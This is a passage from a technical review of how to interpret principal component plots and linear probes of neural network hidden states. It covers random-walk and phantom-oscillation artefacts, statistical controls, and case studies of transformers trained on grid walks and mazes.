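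2. Two points on the walk differ by the steps between them, so the squared distance between them is about the number of those steps. How close two points are depends only on how far apart they are in time.
3. For a long walk of n steps, the projection onto component k is then proportional to cos(πkt/n), where t is the step number. Any two components trace a Lissajous curve.
4. The variance along component k falls as 1/k². Because the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, component k explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the total.

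The first three components explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the walk's variance, so a two-dimensional plot would contain 76% of it even when the steps have no preferred direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the result with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that the projections closely matched the predicted curves. The result also holds when the steps don't follow a bell curve or are larger in some directions than others, as long as they vary in many more independent directions than there are steps.

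Suppose an agent walks to its goal at constant speed while its hidden state drifts at random and carries no information about the goal. By the formula above, the first component from that episode has a correlation of 0.99 with the remaining distance (the sign is arbitrary). Pooling many episodes weakens the effect because independent drifts go in different directions. But if the hidden state's steps also have a constant average direction, the first component aligns with that direction. A network that only counts time steps could drift this way in every episode.

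Real recurrent networks usually forget, which also weakens the effect. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed a walk that is pulled back towards the origin, xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ. It behaves like an ordinary random walk at first, then wanders at a roughly fixed distance from the origin. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, their formula gives the first component only about 2% of the variance. Large arcs are therefore mainly a risk when a recording is short compared with the network's memory.

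The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* recommends the random walk as the null hypothesis for any ordered data with memory. Before interpreting a curved trajectory of hidden states, a researcher can simulate random walks with the same number of steps and dimensions and the same rate of forgetting, and see whether they curve the same way.

### Small shifts look like extra components

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) identifies two causes of misleading waves in brain recordings. The data may be smooth over time or space, or many units may respond in the same way but at slightly different times or places.

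A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its derivatives, explains the effect of shifts. Let f(x) be a bump of activity at one place in a corridor. A unit whose bump is shifted by a small distance δ has activity

f(x − δ) ≈ f(x) − δ·f′(x) + ½δ²·f″(x)

Every unit's activity is thus a mixture of the same three curves, in proportions that depend on its shift. The first component looks like the bump, the second like its slope and the third like its curvature. The slope is positive on one side of the peak and negative on the other, so the second component seems to code which side of the place the agent is on. If the bumps are bell-shaped and the typical shift is half their width (both measured as standard deviations), the second component has about a tenth of the first one's variance, which is enough to see in a plot.

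Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, found components of this kind in 832 neurons from monkeys that compared two vibrations on a fingertip. Several components related to the monkeys' decision resembled derivatives of each other. The researchers thought this was probably because the neurons differed slightly in timing. Without that explanation, a reader might take the components for separate stages of the decision.

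In their commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording point out that principal component analysis of natural images also produces waves. Many signals vary slowly in similar ways, so very different datasets can have similar components. They conclude that any result from such a projection is compatible with "a large family of potential realities".

### Grid-cell patterns from place-cell inputs

Waves in the components matter particularly for spatial coding because they resemble the activity of grid cells in the brain. A grid cell is active at many locations arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern, while a place cell is most active at one location. Neuroscientists often take grid cells as evidence that the brain keeps track of position.

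Dordek, Meir and Derdikman (2015), in *Extracting grid characteristics from spatially distributed place cell inputs using non-negative PCA*, simulated an agent wandering around a square space covered by the firing fields of place cells. Cells with nearby fields were active together and the space was statistically uniform, so the covariance matrix was again Toeplitz. Its leading components repeated across the space in a square pattern.

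They then prohibited negative weights, because most connections from place cells to the region with grid cells are excitatory. The pattern became hexagonal. Across about 1,500 simulations, the average score for resemblance to a hexagonal grid rose from 0.26 to 1.07. A small neural network with a biologically inspired learning rule gave nearly the same result, scoring 0.32 with negative weights allowed and 1.01 without them. The version published a year later, *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* (Dordek, Soudry and colleagues, 2016), supports the role of non-negative weights with mathematical analysis as well as simulations.

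The hexagons also required inputs that averaged zero over time or space. Simple bell-shaped place cells did not produce them, but those with an inhibitory surround did. The spacing of the hexagons grew almost in proportion to the width of the place cells. A periodic unit in a trained network may therefore be better evidence about its inputs and the constraints on its weights than about how the network computes position.

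Smoothness can also shape the representation a network learns, not just a researcher's picture of it. The small network had learned these patterns, so they were not an artefact of the analysis, and Dordek and colleagues propose that the brain's grid cells may arise in a similar way. *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2007) describes a model that learned the most slowly changing features of simulated visual input and developed a grid-like code for position and orientation. A further step that made activity sparse turned this code into cells for places, head directions or views, depending only on how the simulated animal moved.

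### When a wave carries meaning

A wave-shaped component can still represent something that matters to the network. Park makes a similar point about physical systems, where principal component analysis can locate a phase transition if the leading wave is related to the quantity that changes at the transition, and fails otherwise. The component has the same shape in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

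Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, defend a component plot on these grounds. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks learned a vector for each number, and these vectors formed a helix when projected onto three principal components, with the numbers in order along it.

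A smooth drift along the number line could also produce a curve of this kind, but Kitouni and colleagues give three reasons to think their helix is more than that. For the first, they kept only the leading principal components of the activations, set the others to zero and ran the rest of the network. The network kept most of its accuracy with relatively few components. This shows that it relies on those directions, but it is weak evidence about the helix, because the leading components of smooth data would also contain most of the information about a smoothly varying target.

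The second reason is stronger. In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. But the leading components of the vectors for proton numbers included a split between even and odd numbers. Alternation between neighbours is the fastest possible wave, and it had the least variance of all on the ring of eight positions. Similarity that falls steadily with distance cannot make it a leading component.

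Finally, they fitted a helix to part of the projection and changed its shape. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, and widening it sharpened the downward curves in the predictions. They connected these effects to terms in a standard formula for nuclear binding energy. The geometry therefore affected the network's predictions, which a plot alone could not have established.

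Another way to support an interpretation is to find an independent measurement that changes at the same point as the component. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tracked small transformers through training and projected their outputs onto two components. Some trajectories turned back partway along the second component. The researchers warn that random walks also produce such turning points, and they interpreted theirs only because they coincided with a separate measurement, the point in training when the model's error on unfamiliar tasks was lowest.

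They also found that snapshots taken at equal intervals gave fairly different curves from snapshots concentrated early in training. Plots of navigation recordings depend on sampling in the same way, as the corridor example with a moving goal showed.

### What a map-like plot does show

A map-like plot is good evidence that nearby positions have similar hidden states. This is informative because a network could give every node an unrelated state, and the table for the 3×3 grid shows that no map would then appear. If the nodes have arbitrary names, as in the walks that Baumgartner and colleagues used, the similarity must come from the walks and how the network processes them, not from the names.

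Hidden states for nearby places could be similar for several reasons. The network may compute coordinates, or a transformer may just mix information from recent tokens, which come from neighbouring nodes on a walk. For real places, the names of nearby towns tend to occur in similar texts. A code for position relative to a fixed goal would also produce this similarity.

The distances between hidden states contain more information than the plot. If a network stores the coordinates linearly, as h = x·a + y·b with a and b perpendicular and of equal length, doubling the distance between two positions makes the squared distance between their hidden states four times as large. In the random 3×3 network with ρ = 0.5, doubling the distance from one step to two makes it only 1.5 times as large, and each further step adds less. The first two components also capture all the spatial variance in the linear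 code, whereas the random network has further components that vary with position in bowl and saddle shapes.

Neither pattern is decisive alone. Place cells form an absolute code, but the squared distances between their population states also level off, because positions far enough apart activate entirely different cells. Other information in the hidden state, such as the agent's last move, can add components to a perfectly linear code. A more direct test is to measure how similarity falls with distance in the trained network, generate random states with the same relationship as a null model, and check whether they give an equally good map with about the same variance in each component.

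## What the number of dimensions and data points does to a projection

A hidden state may have hundreds of dimensions, while a grid may have only nine or sixteen nodes. This imbalance affects how much variance two components explain, how close two directions are to perpendicular, and how well a probe fits, even in data with no spatial structure. Most of these effects have a known size, so researchers can compare a result with the value expected by chance.

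### Few points span few dimensions

Centring sixteen class means makes them sum to zero, so any fifteen of them determine the last. They therefore span at most 15 dimensions, even if each has 768 numbers, and the first two principal components account for at least 2/15 of the variance, or about 13%. If the means are independent noise with equal variance in all 768 dimensions, this share rises to about 16%, because principal component analysis picks the directions in which the noise happens to vary most.

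The minimum share of variance that the top two principal components can explain rises as the number of points falls. It is 25% for nine nodes, 67% for four rooms and 100% for three. Explaining 70% of the variance with two components is therefore notable on a 4×4 grid but close to meaningless for four rooms.

Noise components can also look spatial. With sixteen nodes, a correlation of 0.5 between a component and the row number has a p-value just under 0.05. About two times in three, at least one of the fifteen noise components has a correlation this strong, so a researcher who searches through them will usually find a "row component".

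Real differences between nodes do not necessarily form a map. *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* (Patterson, Price and Reich, 2006) shows that K genetically distinct populations produce K − 1 meaningful components if there are enough genetic markers. Likewise, sixteen nodes with unrelated hidden states would produce fifteen meaningful components without forming a map.

### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

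The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. If we use the first direction as a coordinate axis, the cosine is the second direction's coordinate along that axis. The squares of the second direction's coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, which gives the cosine a typical size of 1/√d. For d = 768, this is 0.036.

A near-zero cosine between the probe directions for row and column, like the one reported for a model trained on grid walks, is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to keep the two coordinates separate, because two unrelated directions would give the same result. A cosine of 0.5 would be far more informative, since it is 14 times the typical size for unrelated directions.

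The relevant d can be much smaller than the length of the vector. If directions come from activity with unequal variances λ, the typical cosine between them is about 1/√k, where k = (Σλ)²/Σλ² is an effective number of dimensions. If activity is spread evenly over only 20 of the 768 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.22. A cosine of 0.2 between two probe directions could then be due to chance, even though it is far above 0.036, the typical value for all 768 dimensions.

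### Probes with more weights than examples

A linear probe on 768 dimensions has 769 parameters per coordinate, counting the bias, so it can usually fit any labels perfectly on up to 769 training examples. With more examples, random labels still give an average training R² of p/(n − 1), where p is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. With 768 dimensions and 1,000 examples, that is 0.77.

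Held-out scores avoid this problem, but they depend on what researchers hold out. Suppose a network gives each of nine cells in a corridor an unrelated hidden state that is the same on every visit. A probe trained on some walks will predict position perfectly on other walks, because it only has to memorise nine states. It would do equally well if someone renumbered the cells at random. Leaving out one cell at a time exposes the memorisation, because the probe then predicts the average position of the other eight, which gives an R² of −0.27.

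A probe can still score well on left-out cells if the states vary smoothly along the corridor, because it can interpolate between neighbours. For example, if the states are random but their similarity halves with each step, the probe with the smallest weights that fit the eight remaining cells reaches a held-out R² of 0.73. A good score on unseen places therefore rules out memorised place names, but it does not show that the network has a position axis.

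### Tied components

If an agent covers a square room evenly and its network stores x and y with equal gain, the principal axes are as arbitrary as those of the 3×3 grid. But in a room 10% longer than it is wide, the variance along the length is 21% larger, and by North's rule of thumb, 200 independent samples are usually enough to align the components with the walls. This alignment can look meaningful even when the network treats all directions alike and only the room's shape causes it.

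The components also depend on where the agent spends its time. Patterson and colleagues note that their axes depend on relative sample sizes, so differences between heavily sampled populations count for more. If an agent lingers near its goal, differences between places near the goal would similarly have more influence on the components.

Comparing whole planes avoids part of the problem. In Patterson and colleagues' plot of Thai, Chinese and Japanese genomes, the first two components together clearly separated the Japanese group, but neither did alone. Correlating each component separately with group membership would have understated the structure.

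Components fitted to different recordings also have different axes, so two maps made from episodes with different goals may differ only because the software rotated or reflected one of them. *From Signals to Trajectories* (Hadid, Abdelhedi et al., 2026), a primer on brain recordings, recommends projecting all conditions into one shared space before comparing them.

### The detection threshold

Principal component analysis can miss a real signal if the signal is too weak for the amount of data. Patterson and colleagues call this a "phase change" because detection goes from nearly impossible to easy over a narrow range of signal strength.

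Their argument builds on a result by Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. Suppose noise has variance 1 in every direction and a real signal adds variance s along one direction. For hidden states with p dimensions and n independent samples, the threshold is

s = √(p/n)

Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue behaves as it would for pure noise, and in large datasets the first component is essentially uncorrelated with the true direction. Above the threshold, the first component starts to line up with the signal. With 768 dimensions and 768 samples, the threshold is 1, so position has to add as much variance along its direction as the noise already has there. With 76,800 samples, the threshold is 0.1, so position has to add only a tenth as much variance as the noise.

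A probe is less limited because it uses the position labels. The direction of the simplest probe is given by the covariance of each hidden dimension with position. The table compares the two methods for 768 samples in 768 dimensions, using large-sample formulas. Each entry is the squared cosine between the estimated direction and the true one, so 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

| Variance added by position (noise = 1) | First principal component | Direction of covariance with position |
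|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

This may partly explain why Redman and colleagues found location in their recurrent networks with partial least squares but not in the leading principal components. Real hidden states are a harder case than the one in the table, because some non-spatial directions have far more variance than others and become the leading components regardless of sample size.

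Patterson and colleagues checked the threshold with simulated genomes from two populations. They kept the number of individuals times the number of markers at about a million and varied how far the populations had diverged. They found no statistical significance below the predicted threshold and usually enormous significance above it. In a smaller simulation, the widely used clustering program STRUCTURE began to work at about the same point as principal component analysis. The researchers suspect that no method that works without labels would do much better.

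A projection that shows no map is therefore weak evidence against a spatial code unless the researcher shows that the recording was large enough to reveal one. The significance test that Patterson and colleagues propose does not transfer easily to hidden states, because it assumes that all directions would have equal variance if there were no structure. They consider this assumption natural for genetic data from a single well-mixed population but not for most other data. Even in genetics, a significant component can be an artefact. One that they found correlated with the laboratory plates that had held the samples.

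### What the common controls can refute

The common controls keep and destroy different properties, so each tests a different claim. That claim fails if the original result is no better than the control.

| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled position labels | Hidden states and the set of labels | The link between state and position | The probe score is above chance |
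| Control task with one random label per item | Hidden states and the identity of each item | The relation between items, such as distance | The probe reads out a general property rather than memorised items |
| Untrained network | Architecture and inputs | Everything learned | Training produced the pattern |
| Covariance-matched surrogates | Smoothness and correlations between units | How units respond jointly to each condition | The pattern needs more than smooth, correlated activity |
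| Random planes | Hidden states and behaviour | The reason for choosing this plane | The chosen plane is special |
| Matched number of units or components | The activity of those retained | Any advantage from having more of them | One network or signal has a better code than another |

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the position labels of individual hidden states is the easiest control to run, but usually also the easiest to beat. It breaks the link between hidden states and position, but it also makes the labels jump between time steps, whereas a real agent moves smoothly. A slow drift in the hidden state could therefore match the real labels better than any shuffled ones, even if the hidden state doesn't code position. Shifting the whole sequence of labels by a random number of steps keeps them smooth, which makes it a fairer comparison for a single long recording.

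A control task keeps the items intact instead. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the method for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 labels and used that label for every occurrence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

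A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A non-linear probe with 1,000 hidden units, which could memorise almost any labelling, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered control accuracy to 80.6% but left real accuracy at 97.2%. Ranking layers by selectivity (real accuracy minus control accuracy) could also give a different order from ranking them by real accuracy. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second, but the second had a selectivity of 31.4 points, compared with 26.0 for the first.

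For a grid, the matching control assigns each node random coordinates that stay fixed throughout the experiment. With sixteen nodes and 768-dimensional states, a linear probe may well learn these as easily as the real coordinates. A high score on nodes used to train the probe would then show only that the network distinguishes the nodes, not that it represents them in a coordinate system. Testing on held-out nodes avoids this problem, because the probe cannot predict their random coordinates from those of the other nodes.

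Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as a sign that the result is ambiguous. It does not prove that the code is absent. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control's one-label-per-word rule because it removes the ambiguity of natural language and can leave a trivial look-up task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially on a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. A network that learned to distinguish its nodes more sharply could therefore lose selectivity while its spatial code stayed the same.

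### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture and inputs as the trained one, but its weights are random. It is an important control for networks trained to navigate, because a recurrent network retains traces of recent inputs even before training. If those inputs include views of the room or the agent's own velocity, a probe may recover position from the traces.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how easily an analysis can find meaning in an untrained network. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show responses to human emotions, because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper applied a similarly uncorrected analysis to a randomly initialised BERT, a language model, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some principal components correlated (p < 0.05) with whether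 a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

The number of tests explains most of the correlations. Checking 20 components at each of 12 layers would give about 12 such correlations by chance. According to the paper, a standard correction should remove these, and the greater concern is effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network, which correcting for the number of tests does not address.

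The paper lists other controls that isolate different causes. Resetting only some layers can show which layers the pattern depends on, and partly trained copies can show when it appears. Random rotations of the hidden states help test claims about single units, such as a unit that resembles a grid cell, but not principal component plots or ordinary linear probes, which give the same result after any rotation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating such controls "a low bar", since a pattern can require training and still have several incompatible explanations.

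### Surrogates that keep the covariance

Simple shuffles often remove too much of the data's structure. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, a study of brain recordings, points out that shuffling time points preserves the data's dimensionality but not their smoothness, while shuffling task conditions does the reverse. A result that beats either shuffle may show only that the data have the property that shuffle removed.

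Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, developed a stricter test for rotations in brain activity during reaching. They compared two simulated populations of 200 neurons, one in which each neuron responded to arm velocity with its own delay and one in which shared oscillations drove all the neurons. jPCA, a method that finds planes of rotation within the leading principal components, showed strong rotations in both.

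1. For each neuron separately, reassign its complete responses to randomly chosen reach directions.
2. Swap the responses to pairs of directions within a neuron, and keep each swap that brings the covariances between neurons closer to the original.
3. Stop when the covariances are more than 95% similar to the original, then measure the rotation.
4. Repeat up to 1,000 times and count how often the rotation is stronger than in the original data.

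The rotations from delayed velocity responses remained after this treatment (p = 0.71), so they did not depend on how the neurons responded jointly to each direction. The treatment removed the rotations from shared oscillations (p < 0.001), as well as those in monkey recordings and a trained recurrent network. Without step 2, the shuffle removed the rotations in both simulated populations, so an ordinary shuffle would have made the delay artefact look like a real finding.

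The test can also reject genuine dynamics, so Michaels and colleagues recommend it as an additional control. If the shared oscillations had the same phase for every reach, for example, exchanging reaches would leave the rotation intact. The test also needs enough data. In random subsets of the monkey recordings, the rotations generally became significant only with more than 30 neurons and more than 8 reach conditions.

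In 2017, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham introduced a related method, tensor maximum entropy, which generates new random data instead of rearranging the existing data. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* describes the generated data as preserving the covariances across neurons, conditions and time, but not the interactions between them.

These surrogate methods have limited use when the data are just a table of positions by hidden dimensions. A principal component plot depends only on the similarities between positions, so surrogates that keep those similarities will produce about the same map. The methods are more useful when the data have a further dimension, such as time or goal location, and the claim is about how position interacts with it.

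The feedback-controller study also shows why comparisons need equal numbers of signals. Its rotations in neural activity were significant against these surrogates, but not after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the smaller number of muscle and movement signals. Comparing the results without this matching would have confused the number of signals with the strength of the dynamics.

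Probes on networks of different widths also differ in how freely they can fit the data. Researchers can equalise this by keeping the same number of principal components from each network, and one comparison of language models keeps 300. However, this can discard a code that occupies low-variance directions.

### Random planes and codes with little variance

A plane can hold very little variance and still predict behaviour. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from recordings of 44 brain regions in 25 mice. The researchers used rotational component analysis, which finds the plane in which activity circulates most consistently in one direction. They fitted the plane to activity recorded at rest, then used it to analyse a task in which the mice had to pull a lever after a tone.

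The rotational plane held 0.6% of the total variance, compared with 87% for the first two principal components. A random plane in 44 dimensions would hold 4.5% on average. But the mice's activity in the rotational plane when the tone sounded helped predict whether they would pull the lever. Chen and colleagues measured how steeply the probability of a response changed across each plane, after scaling its two axes to equal variance. The gradient was 0.151 in the rotational plane, near the top of the range for 2,000 random planes, compared with 0.078 in the jPCA plane and 0.050 in the principal component plane.

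The prediction was still only modestly accurate. In sessions not used to fit it, a trial with a response scored higher than a trial without one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then trained a recurrent network with 64 hidden units on a simplified version of the task. A brief cue arrived at a random time, and the network had to move its output as far as possible in one direction over the next ten steps. Training changed only the recurrent weights and biases. They chose the three planes from the network's activity without a cue, so the response could not influence the choice. To compare the planes, they ran 20,000 new trials, recorded the hidden state one step before each cue and measured the strength of the response. They also drew 1,000 random planes.

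| Plane | Gradient in the mice | Gradient in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Rotational component analysis | 0.151 | 0.268 |
| jPCA | 0.078 | 0.255 |
| First two principal components | 0.050 | 0.254 |

In the network, the rotational plane was more closely related to the response than any of the 1,000 random planes. A randomly drawn plane would do this about once in 1,001 tries, so the result is strong evidence that the rotational plane's relation to the response is unusually close.

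The comparison with random planes is weak evidence that rotation explains the gradient. Ordinary principal component analysis does not use rotation or the order of time steps, yet its plane had a gradient only 5% smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network's activity is probably low-dimensional because the task is simple, so different methods may find the same plane. If so, almost any method that found the active dimensions would do better than random planes, most of which mix those dimensions with inactive ones. The random planes also all come from one trained network, so they cannot show whether another training run would give the same result.

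The mouse data support the specific claim better because the rotational gradient in those data was three times that of the principal components. Neither comparison shows that the rotation causes the response. Testing that would require changing the activity in that plane.

A spatial claim needs the same two comparisons. A plane said to encode goal distance should predict an agent's choices better than 1,000 random planes do, and better than the leading principal components and planes that researchers choose for absolute position. The score must also be independent of how researchers chose the plane. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method's higher rotation scores are not an independent test, because the method maximises that score. Similarly, a plane chosen by regression on position will tend to look like a map in the data used to choose it.

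## Networks trained to move through grids and mazes

On a small grid, a code for available moves or for displacement from the start is easily mistaken for a code for position. This is a concern for the GPT-2 models of Baumgartner and colleagues, whose grids had only 16 nodes. Experiments with mazes and Manhattan's streets provide more direct evidence, because researchers changed the hidden states and checked whether the network moved differently.

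### Random walks and shortest paths on a 4×4 grid

Baumgartner and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2 small, each on a million examples. Every example gave the 16 nodes new names, so the model could not memorise a layout and had to infer it from text such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef".

| Model | What it read | What it had to produce | Accuracy on this task | Accuracy on 5×5 grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
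| Walk-trained | Random walks of 120 steps | The next move and node | Above 96% after 30 steps | 98.3% for the next step |
| Hamiltonian | A path visiting every node exactly once | A shortest path between two nodes | 100% | 3.6% for paths between opposite edges |
| Mixed | Random walks of 10 to 50 steps, after Hamiltonian training | A shortest path between two nodes | Above 97% | 42.2% for shortest paths |

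The walk-trained model was always right after two or three steps of a walk, but its accuracy fell to 71% at about 11 steps and then recovered. Early on it favoured reversing its last move, which is always legal. The researchers interpret the recovery as a switch from this habit to using a map.

A walker's displacement from its starting node can be worked out from the first step onward, but its absolute position can be worked out only after the walk has revealed enough of the grid's borders. After "ab EAST cd", for example, the walker could have moved between any of 12 pairs of neighbouring nodes. Scoring the probe separately for early and late steps would therefore help to distinguish absolute from relative coding.

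### The map and the cosine

In the walk-trained model, the plot of node averages was noisy in layers 1 to 3 and looked like a grid by layer 7. The R² of a linear probe for the coordinates rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8. The researchers used 500 examples per layer, fewer than the probe's 768 weights per coordinate, so an unrestricted probe could have fitted its training data perfectly at every layer. The low score at layer 1 suggests that they scored the probe on held-out data or restricted it.

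The main text also says that the first two principal components align with the grid's axes, and gives a cosine similarity of −0.0415. According to the appendix, this number compares the probe's weight vectors for the two coordinates, and the researchers take it as a sign that the model represents the coordinates independently. It cannot be the cosine between two principal components, because those are perpendicular by construction.

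The reported cosine is close to 0.036, the typical size for unrelated directions in 768 dimensions, so it could be due to chance. It also doesn't measure alignment, which would require comparing each component with the probe direction for the matching coordinate. A cosine near 1 in that comparison would be good evidence of alignment.

### Position or available moves

By layers 11 and 12, the hidden states no longer formed a grid. Each corner had its own cluster, edge nodes clustered with others that allowed the same three moves, and the four central nodes merged into one cluster. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the model first builds a map and then reorganises it by available moves.

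A code for available moves could also explain much of the earlier map. Suppose a network stores only whether each of the four moves is possible. On a 4×4 grid, only the first column has no west exit, and only the last has no east exit, so both can be identified exactly. If both exits exist, the best guess is halfway between the second and third columns, which is off by half a square. The squared error averages 0.125 over the four columns and the variance of the column number is 1.25, so R² = 1 − 0.125/1.25 = 0.90.

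| Grid | R² for coordinates from available moves alone |
|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1 |
| 4×4 | 0.90 |
| 5×5 | 0.80 |
| 10×10 | 0.49 |

These values weight every node equally. On a random walk, which visits central nodes more often, the value for a 4×4 grid is 0.87. The reported 0.93 is only slightly higher, so available moves could account for most of that score.

The plot is even less useful for distinguishing the two explanations because, according to its caption, the walks were on 3×3 grids. Each of the nine nodes on such a grid has a different set of available moves, so a network that stored only these moves would produce a perfect map.

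A better test would compare nodes with the same available moves, such as the four central nodes of a 4×4 grid. If a probe could tell these apart by row and column at layer 8, available moves could not be the reason. Larger grids would also help because they have more interior nodes, all with the same available moves.

The model must distinguish these nodes somehow, because when given a direction, it named the next node correctly every time, even though neighbouring central nodes allow the same moves. But it could do this with a relative code. To name the node to the east, it only has to find an earlier node that is one step east of the current one.

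### Displacement from the start

Baumgartner and colleagues do not report a probe for displacement from the start or say where the walks started. If every walk began at the same node, no probe could distinguish displacement from position. If the starts were spread evenly over the grid, displacement alone would predict position with an R² of at most about 0.5, but displacement and available moves together would give an R² of 0.91, again close to the reported score.

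Networks can easily compute a walk's displacement from its starting point. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* shows how small transformers did this on an open lattice. Each walk began at the origin and had to reach a set endpoint after 20 steps, and the models read up to eight moves.

1. The first attention layer gives every past move about the same weight.
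2. It turns opposite moves into opposite vectors, so that a step east and a step west cancel.
3. Their average is the displacement from the start divided by the number of steps, (x/t, y/t). The network also stores a separate signal for time.
4. Later layers turn these quantities into probabilities for the next move.

A linear function of x/t, y/t and log t explained 86% to 99% of the variance in the hidden states after attention. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary probe score, because these quantities account for most of the activity at that stage. But every walk started at the origin, so the experiment could not separate absolute position from displacement.

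Next-move predictions alone do not explain this code. In one version, obstacles gave three positions the same next-move probabilities but different probabilities for later moves, and the hidden states after attention still distinguished them. Recurrent networks predicted equally well but mixed the same quantities with other activity. A clear map may therefore depend more on the architecture than on how well a network tracks position.

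### Removing the direction tokens

Baumgartner and colleagues also tested up to which layer the walk-trained model depends on the direction tokens. They gave it walks that were one move short of closing a loop, so the correct answer was the name of the starting node. They set the hidden states of all direction tokens except the last to zero at the input to a chosen layer, and left the node tokens unchanged.

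For loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy was near zero with this intervention in the early layers and 100% with it from layer 8 on. For two-move loops, which only reverse the last step, accuracy was already 100% by layer 2. The early failures are unsurprising, since the network has to read the directions at some point. The success from layer 8 on implies that the other tokens by then hold everything the model needs from the earlier directions to finish the loop.

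A plot cannot show this, because a map could appear in the node tokens while the model still relied on the direction tokens. The ablation result is also consistent with the probe's score, which levelled off at about the same layer. But the ablation doesn't identify the frame of reference. A loop closes when its moves add up to zero, so a network that tracked only displacement from the start could pass the test.

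The Hamiltonian and mixed models recovered only gradually as the ablation moved to later layers, and they depended on the direction tokens throughout. The researchers conclude that these models keep adding up moves instead of using a stable map. That may be right, but these models had to write out a whole shortest path, while the third model only had to name one node, so some of the difference could come from the task. Giving all three models the same task would settle this.

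Another intervention showed a clear relative signal. The researchers transplanted the first attention layer's output at a direction token into a different walk. In 97.4% of trials, the model then predicted the node that lay in the transplanted direction from the current node in the new walk. The transplanted vector therefore worked mainly as a one-step displacement that applied anywhere on the grid.

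### Mirrored positions

In plots of the Hamiltonian model, nodes on opposite sides of the grid's horizontal midline appeared in almost the same place. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the model compressed its representation by exploiting symmetries in the Hamiltonian paths. They give the nodes (0,0) and (0,2) as an example, but these would be mirror images on a 3×3 grid, not on the 4×4 grid they describe.

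The model must still distinguish mirrored nodes, because it found every shortest path in its usual task, and routes to the top and bottom of the grid need different moves. The difference must be in other components or at other tokens. Smooth data could also produce such a plot, since some of the slow waves that principal component analysis finds have equal values at mirrored positions. A probe for the row, trained on all dimensions, would show whether the two halves share a code.

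### Maze solvers from 2023 and 2024

Earlier, in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained transformers to solve mazes written as text, then looked inside the models for a map of the walls and passages. Each text listed the pairs of connected cells in random order, such as "(1,2) <--> (1,3)", followed by a start, a target and the shortest path. Every cell had its own token, so the input already supplied an absolute frame, but the model still had to assemble the connections into a maze.

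The researchers trained linear probes to detect each wall from the hidden state of a single token, the marker that opens the path. In the best model, the probes worked best at layer 2, with an average accuracy above 90%. Part of this accuracy required no information from the hidden state because the outer walls are always present, as the paper notes. These make up a sixth of the walls probed in a 6×6 maze. If the maze has no loops and every cell is reachable, always giving the more common answer for each wall would be right about 65% of the time.

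They also found that tokens for nearby cells had similar embeddings, but only over short distances. They argue that the random order of the list rules out proximity in the text as the cause, but proximity could still contribute, because each connection names two neighbouring cells side by side and the solution path moves between neighbours. Such local similarity can produce a smooth map even if the model doesn't encode coordinates.

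The wall probes became accurate at about the same time in training that the model's performance improved. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the model used the representation. Some of their other models performed well even though linear probes could not decode the maze.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tested directly whether a transformer uses its internal representation of a maze. To isolate the activity for each connection between maze cells, they used a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns, without labels, a large dictionary of "features" and reconstructs each hidden state from a few of them. They then used decision trees to find the features that indicated a particular connection.

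Two models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, attention heads in the first layer copied information about the two cells of each connection to the semicolon after it. Terry represented each connection with one feature, while Stan used a specific feature together with a general one that appeared for every connection. The researchers think this is why earlier attempts to change mazes along a single probe direction had failed.

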